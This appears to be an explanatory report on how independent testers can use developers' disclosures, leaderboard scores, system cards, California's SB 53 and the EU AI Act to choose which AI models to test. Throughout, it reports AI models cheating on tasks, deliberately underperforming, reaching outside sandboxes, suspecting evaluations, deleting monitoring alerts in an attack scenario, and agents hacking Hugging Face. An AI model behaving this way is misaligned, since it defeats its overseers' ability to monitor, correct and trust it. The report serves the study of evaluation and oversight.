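Among these four companies, lower transparency did not consistently go with more cheating. xAI tied for the lowest transparency score, and its Grok 4.7 had the second-highest cheating rate of the 20 models. But a tester who started with the least transparent company would turn to OpenAI next, since it scored below both Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of all. The tester would not test Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest rate, until they reached Google.

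No company score could have put these models in the right order, because Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than Gemini 4 Neon but less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Whether a tester ranked Google as safer or less safe than xAI, the ranking would be wrong about one of the Google models. The cheating rates of the two Google models differ by 55 percentage points.

The developer's name was still a somewhat useful signal. Faisal notes that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A tester who left those two companies until last would have done well on this test, but the transparency scores don't capture the reasons. The model's generation may also help. Claude Opus 5.5 had a much lower rate than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

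Documents about individual models would be a fairer basis for comparison than a company-wide score. Some developers publish detailed ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on outside safety testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. Someone could code such reports for missing information, as the Agent Index does, and check whether the gaps correlate with the same models' cheating rates.

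Even that comparison would rest on few cases. The 20 models come from a handful of developers, and related models share training methods and often documents, so they are not independent observations. The individual rates are also uncertain: the 95% range, or a similar range, for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which overlaps with the estimates for several other models. The Transparency Index describes companies in 2025, while most of the cheating rates are for models released late in 2026. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

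TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that a safe model's cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. A tester who set the threshold that low would count every model in the table as faulty, so no signal could help the tester choose among them.

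Cheating is also only one behaviour, and models rank differently on different tests. Fakti.bg reports that on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, 2.3% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A tester can't tell from a company's silence about safety in general which of these faults to look for.

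The results of two cheating tests can differ just as much. CheatBench, a benchmark run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, plants shortcuts such as a ready-made answer and doesn't expressly forbid the model to use them. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the lowest cheating rate in September was 48.2%, for OpenAI's Astra, and the highest was 81.5%, for Grok 4.6. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of some game tasks and in 100% of the tasks that involved writing reports or answering complex questions. In later results reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, while Grok's was 78% and Gemini's was 75%.

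Grok did badly on both benchmarks, so its high cheating rate is probably not an accident of one test. But how often a model cheats also depends on how the task is set up. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that a simple instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Companies that build agents on someone else's model write those instructions, but they rarely publish safety evaluations of the finished agents.

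## Llama 4 Maverick: when the model tested is not the model released

How often a model cheats depends on its instructions, and most other test scores also depend on exactly what the tester ran and how. A developer can therefore publish a true score that is a poor guide to the system people use. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a leaderboard score from a different version of the model.

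Meta released Maverick on April 5 for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a popular public leaderboard. That score put the experimental version second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd as of April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

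### How LMArena turns votes into ranks

LMArena, previously called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. They vote for the better answer or declare a tie, and then see the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model the score that best accounts for all the votes together. On Arena's scale, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, the probability that model A beats model B is

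1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time. Models are ranked by score, so where many have similar scores, a few points can move a model several places. Arena now also publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error.

Voters may prefer an answer because of how it is presented. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, introduced an optional adjustment called style control. It estimates how much an answer gains from its length, headers, bold text and lists, and removes that effect from the scores. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth. The adjustment probably removed only part of the model's advantage from presentation, because it doesn't cover tone or emojis, and the experimental version used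 a lot of emojis.

### What Meta disclosed

Meta said the version on LMArena was experimental and built for chat. It didn't say in the announcement that this version wasn't included in the download, or how many versions it had tried. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, noticed the wording and pointed out in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that the leaderboard model was "just a different model". According to VentureBeat, he also found that a chart on Meta's download site used a version "optimized for conversationality".

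Going by the score alone, a tester looking for weak models would have taken Maverick for one of the best and seen little reason to test it. But a close reading of the sentence would have shown that the score belonged to a different version, which was a good reason to test the public one. Nobody could learn from Meta's documents how much the two versions differed.

LMArena responded on April 8 in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as LMArena expected, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups for public review and promised to tighten its rules.

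The released model's 32nd place on LMArena is also an incomplete measure of its abilities. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time. It scored 49 on an index of seven standard tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind DeepSeek's V3. It did badly on a test of understanding long stories, scoring 28.1% against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maverick was a reasonably good model with some weak areas, which its LMArena rank did little to identify.

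### Training on the test, and picking a model for each test

Critics also accused Meta of training the model on test questions. Their source was an unverified forum post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, which alleged that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the last stage of training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said the claim was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He said users were seeing uneven quality because hosting services hadn't yet set the model up properly.

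His explanation is plausible for some of the complaints. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI ran another open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosting services. On the same science questions, the model scored around 80% on some services and below 40% on others. Epoch AI also found that hosts tend to serve new models worse than established ones. But hosting problems can't excuse the leaderboard claim, since Meta had submitted a different model.

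In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account calls for some caution because he was openly critical of Meta as he left, but it fits what the company had disclosed about LMArena. It doesn't support the accusation of training on test questions.

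Using a different version of a model for each benchmark can mislead even when every score is accurate. Suppose one version scores 90 on chat and 60 on mathematics, and another scores 70 and 80. A developer who reports 90 for chat and 80 for mathematics is reporting a combination that neither version achieves. A tester can detect this by running both benchmarks on the released model. Detecting that a model was trained on the test questions takes new questions of the same kind, because the model would score just as well on the original ones the second time.

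### Why the best of several versions scores too high

Picking the highest scorer from several versions inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some random error, and the version that comes first has usually had a lucky error. If N versions have the same true score, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

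expected highest score = true score + c × standard error,

where c depends only on N. It is 0 for a single version and grows slowly as N increases.

On Arena's scale, the standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the opponents are evenly matched and their own scores are well established. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good versions tried | c | Overstatement with 1,000 votes each | Overstatement with 3,000 votes each |
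|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The row for 27 matters because Meta tested 27 unreleased models under code names before the release of Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports this count, based on about 5,800 match-ups collected from the site between January and March 2025. It also found another 16 Meta models on the site's separate leaderboard for images and ten from Google on the main leaderboard. Developers could see the results privately and did not have to publish them.

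The researchers also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. At that spacing, overstating a model's score by 22 points would raise it five or six places. The spacing may be different near the top, but luck probably explains only a small part of the gap between second and 32nd. The rest is more likely due to tuning the experimental version to please voters.

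Arena disputed much of the paper. It correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but the paper's criticism is that a developer who can discard the lower score turns random error into a steady advantage. Arena had a stronger case against the paper's simulation, whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Singh and colleagues also report the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It added that the advantage disappears as new votes come in, because the developer can't select those.

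Arena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best model. That is true when the versions really differ and the developer releases the best one. Meta did not release its high-scoring version, so its users did not get that benefit.

Both sides have interests here. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta, while Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

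Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on questions similar to those in a test, rather than the test questions themselves. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, a developer could truthfully deny training on test questions and have gained a lot from training on similar ones.

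Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's full public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ. Developers may still test several versions privately, but Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the release.

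### The same model with different software

A developer's reported score can differ widely from an outside researcher's even when the developer has submitted the right model. OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 48.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Alejandro Cuadron, an outside researcher, got about 30%, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*.

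OpenAI and Cuadron had used different agent software, which gives the model its instructions and tools. OpenAI used Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed procedure, and Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model decide how to proceed. Cuadron argued that OpenHands was the accepted standard at the time, and suspected that Agentless favours models that have memorised solutions. Both figures are correct, much as Epic's sepsis model had several accurate AUROCs under different definitions of sepsis. A tester interested in agents that choose their own steps should have given more weight to the 30%.

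The 19-point gap was large but not extraordinary. Epoch AI later found that changing only the agent software moved scores on the same benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A larger gap appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra achieved this score using special software unavailable to rival developers, and scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the higher one is evidence of what Astra can do with the special software.

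### Checks before using a stated score

Before using a stated score to decide what to test, a tester should check that the version that earned it has exactly the same name as the version on offer. Words such as "experimental" or "optimized for" are a reason to look further. Meta's *Llama 4* page sets a better example. It lists benchmark results for the downloadable models and explains that Meta ran the tests with no worked examples in the prompt, with randomness turned off and without taking a majority vote over several answers. Outsiders can repeat those tests, but they could not repeat the LMArena result without the experimental version.

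The settings to look for include the agent software, how much reasoning the model was allowed, and any tasks left out. For example, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for two of its models because of technical trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would have solved 67% of the full set if it had failed the other 23. Outside testers' settings need the same scrutiny. Artificial Analysis at first marked some of the Llama 4 models' answers wrong because of their phrasing. When it began accepting "The best answer is A", the score of Scout, a Llama 4 model smaller than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43.

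The number of attempts means both how many versions the developer tried and how many times it ran each one. Developers seldom publish how many versions they tried. A tester who doesn't know this can use the table above to judge how much of a lead might be luck, and should ignore an Arena lead of 10 or 20 points between models with only a few thousand votes each.

Finally, the model behind a name can change after the test. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 the site added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator, because the undated name now referred to a newer one. Anyone who looked up the old score under the undated name would have attributed it to the wrong model. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, but didn't explain why in the changelog.

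If the documents leave these points open, a tester can rerun part of the benchmark on the system as it is now served. A random sample of 100 tasks would almost certainly have revealed the o1 discrepancy. With a sample that size, the score of a model that solves 30% of tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and OpenAI's figure was 19 points higher. A sample of 100 would be too small to detect a gap of five points.

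## GPT-5.3-Codex: a system card read against the developer's own safety rules

Some statements in a system card don't include a benchmark score that a tester could check by rerunning the benchmark. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote in the system card that it had no evidence the model could operate on its own over long periods. Whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules depended largely on that statement. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to follow the safety rules they publish.

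### What SB 53 requires

The law, SB 53, applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and places most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what precautions it then takes, including for models that only its own staff use. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

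The law lets a developer decide most of the content of these rules, but requires it to follow the rules it publishes. The developer can even weaken them, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no right to see them.

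SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A California Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The law as enacted allows up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025). Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws passed in New York and Illinois that also deal with safety frameworks and incident reports.

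Under the law, testers can therefore look for contradictions between the promises in each company's framework and the results in its system card.

### The disputed safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks for attackers, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

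A table in the framework lists the risk and required safeguards for each level. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its overseers. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy, but the risk column has one, where OpenAI warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get round sandboxes and monitoring could leave the company unable to track its other risks.

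OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. In a note, OpenAI called the wording of its safety framework "ambiguous". The company had meant to require misalignment safeguards for internal use only when a model rated High in cybersecurity also has long-range autonomy, but the wording could be read as requiring them for every model with that rating.

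The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

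OpenAI's reading is plausible, because the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would clearly address is the one that depends on autonomy. In April 2025, ten months before anyone had a stake in the question, the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

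Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists claims that the company could make in a safeguards report, the document in which staff argue that a model's precautions are sufficient. For misalignment, the first claim is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI was meant to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in such a report, not treat it as a reason to skip one. OpenAI also conceded in the system card that its internal monitoring, which did not operate in real time, would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

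A court might also have to decide which document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same threshold as the law (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

If GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, either reading of the rules required the safeguards. A tester can therefore use the documents to identify one thing worth testing, whether the model had that autonomy, without settling the legal argument.

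### The evidence on autonomy

The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that "we do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It had relied on proxies and named one, TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks. The card includes neither the model's TerminalBench score nor the score that would have indicated long-range autonomy.

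OpenAI assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because the company could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy because the company had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would have needed a reason to rule autonomy out.

Other results in the card suggest considerable autonomy. The model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The exercise called for an attack, so this doesn't show that the model would do the same unprompted, but disabling monitoring is the kind of ability the framework's warning covers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation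 found that the model was still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours.

Other evidence counted against long-range autonomy. Irregular, a security company, ran the model on multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and the model solved none. In Irregular's other challenges, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. OpenAI also didn't report how much the government's experts steered the model during those tens of hours. The results are too mixed to establish long-range autonomy, but they make it hard to accept that OpenAI had no evidence of it.

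### What an independent test would have to measure

A tester could take most of a test's design from the framework's definition. The tester would build a copy of a developer's research network, with realistic sandboxes and monitoring, and give the model a broad goal and no further help. The main result would be how often the model reached the goal. The tester would also record how long the model kept working, whether it recovered from mistakes and whether the monitoring caught the model. OpenAI has published no threshold for long-range autonomy, so the tester would have to set one before seeing the results.

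The tester would also have to decide what counts as human direction. When the model stopped before finishing, Irregular restarted it with a command to resume. A strict tester would count that as human direction. But a short script can restart an agent whenever it stops, so a test without restarts could understate what the model does in practice.

The number of attempts also affects what a test can show. In OpenAI's network scenarios, a model passed if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success on each trial would pass 56% of the time, and one that failed all 16 could still have a true success rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success. When each attempt lasts many hours, 300 is probably beyond most outside testers' budgets, so a test is more likely to refute OpenAI's claim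 than to confirm it.

Ordinary access to the released model would not be enough. OpenAI trained it to refuse some requests and diverts some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, so an outsider could measure those precautions instead of the model's abilities. The disputed rule also concerns internal use, where outsiders cannot access the relevant monitoring.

Finally, testing what the model can do does not show what it tends to do. To measure that tendency, testers give the model ordinary work in which breaking the rules would help, without telling it to attack anything. OpenAI also wrote that it had no evidence of a tendency to misbehave, citing its internal monitoring. But the disputed rule depends on ability, so the autonomy test should come first.

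### What happened next

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling has settled whether the release broke SB 53, and the state's later actions have centred on the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI agents carried out the break-in using newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

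Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, who argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. The wording of the Critical level is again open to dispute, since one of the two ways to reach it requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels".

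California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, but its first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or other serious harm. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

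The lawsuit may produce better evidence than the documents did. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) cites Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who expects that the court could get a fuller account of what happened by making OpenAI hand over records. A settlement could prevent that. The Federal Trade Commission has also begun an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records.

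A tester who had followed up the February contradiction would have been examining autonomy and internal safeguards at OpenAI five months before an attack made both a practical concern. That counts in the method's favour, but the attack involved different models and proves nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex. One case also can't show how often the method works. The Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that releases tend to take priority when they conflict with commitments. Finding out whether such conflicts predict faults would require also testing models from companies that kept their commitments.

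### The candour problem

The Midas Project built much of its case from OpenAI's own admissions. The disputed rule would not have applied if OpenAI had waited for definitive proof before rating the model High. Critics would also have had less to quote if the company had left out its note about ambiguous wording and its remarks on monitoring. Bonta's lawsuit uses OpenAI's publications in the same way. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that he cited the company's report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

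OpenAI's candour was only one reason for the lawsuit. Hugging Face would have known about the attack even if OpenAI had published nothing, and the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Still, other developers can see how prosecutors use a frank report. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* predicted that the law's ban on misleading statements would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception reduces that incentive, and the required transparency report limits how much a company can leave out. But the report only has to cover the assessments that the company's own framework requires.

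Anthropic's figures show how a developer's openness could mislead a tester. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. A tester who looked for the worst published figure would choose Mythos 5, and would miss a rival model with a rate of 60% if its developer had kept the result private or never run the test.

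Candour also benefits the developer. Anthropic could report the improvement from 39% to 3.1% only by disclosing the higher figure, and customers may trust a company more if it looks for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds. Outsiders can also use Anthropic's result to choose a specific fault to test for. If they run the test on several companies' models, including those whose developers published nothing, they can benefit from the disclosure without singling out Anthropic.

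Whether honesty pays also depends on how often testers examine silent developers. Suppose that publishing a bad result costs a developer an amount D in bad publicity and legal trouble. Hiding it costs nothing unless an independent test exposes it, which happens with probability q and then costs S. Publishing is cheaper only if

D < q × S.

If testers expose one hidden fault in ten, being caught must harm a developer more than ten times as much as disclosing the fault would, or hiding it remains the better choice. If they expose four in ten, the threshold falls to two and a half times. A tester who concentrates on candid developers lowers the chance of exposing faults that other developers hide.

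### Models that suspect a test

Independent tests are also limited because models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have been sure of this or behaved differently because of it. But a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use, and Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 3.1% figure may therefore be too low. A bad result is stronger evidence than a good one, because the model misbehaved even though it may have suspected a test.

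Tests of ability have a similar weakness. Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A model might therefore fail an autonomy test that it is capable of passing.

Records of ordinary use are less affected by this problem, because the model is less likely to treat ordinary use as a test. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all agentic uses of its Astra model for misalignment, including during training and evaluation. Records from this monitoring could help an independent tester check what the model can do and what it tends to do, but the tester would need OpenAI's permission or legal authority to see them.

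## The European Union's AI Act: when a regulator may move from files to tests

Some regulators have legal authority over developers that independent testers lack. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and, on certain grounds, test the model. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, have applied since August 2, 2026, and its AI Office exercises them. For AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, the Act leaves most supervision to national authorities. In some cases, it also lets a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, decide that its own system isn't high-risk.

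### Technical files and the compute threshold

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and adopt a copyright policy. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation stays with the company unless the AI Office asks for it, so outside testers usually see only the summary.

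Models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale, carry further duties. Their developers must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A common estimate is

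operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, it takes 1.08 × 10^25 and is just over. There is little reason to expect these two models to behave differently.

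One advantage of compute over a safety score is that a developer can't improve the figure by choosing an easier test. But compute measures the scale of training, not the model's behaviour. It can't help the AI Office choose among the leading models if they all exceed the threshold, and it can miss a small model trained on a larger one's answers. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology advances, and it can designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other criteria, such as its measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

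### Safety reports under the Code of Practice

Developers can show how they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, covering the risks they assessed, the tests they ran and the safeguards they chose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that such codes have limited legal effect. A company that follows the Code is therefore not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

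The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk where this holds. The new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the old one on relevant capability benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

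The exemption saves effort on minor updates, but it makes the AI Office rely on the developer for both the assessment of the earlier model and the comparison with the new one. Capability benchmarks are a weak basis for that comparison because related models can have similar abilities but behave differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reached outside its test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, but if it had done so more often, a coding benchmark might not have detected the change.

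### From requests to evaluations

If the Commission wants more than a developer has sent, *Article 91* of the Act lets it request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent.

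A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, recruited by the European Commission to advise the AI Office, can also issue warnings. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include facts and reasons, and can draw on information the panel gathered itself. An independent tester who finds a dangerous fault could presumably take the results to the panel, so an outside test could start a process that otherwise begins with the developer's files.

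*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting a board of member states' representatives:

- It wants to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk group, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

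For either kind of evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Only the first ground requires the regulator to start with documents. The article doesn't define "insufficient". A file with missing test results would clearly qualify, but a complete but inaccurate file might not. Epic's documentation for its sepsis model, for example, gave a clear accuracy figure, and hospitals discovered the problem by testing. If "insufficient" means only "incomplete", a developer with a polished file is less likely to be tested on the first ground than one with a thin file.

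The second ground avoids this problem. The words "in particular" make an alert one possible reason for an evaluation rather than a requirement, so the AI Office could argue that it may evaluate a systemic-risk model even if it finds no fault with the model's file. Neither ground mentions choosing models at random, but the second may be broad enough to allow routine evaluations, and there may be few enough systemic-risk models to test them all.

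The Omnibus also gave the AI Office separate powers over finished products, such as chatbots, whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. For these products, the European Union's regulation lets the office order access to the system without first finding the company's documents insufficient. The office can also inspect business premises, make a company keep its records, and recover the costs of its supervision from a company that has broken the rules. It may therefore find it easier to test a chatbot than the model inside it.

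### Providers that classify their own systems

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety-critical parts of certain regulated products, or if they are intended for a use listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of listed uses. High-risk systems must meet much stricter requirements, but *Article 6* allows an exception for a listed use where the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be intended for at least one of the following:

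- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work.

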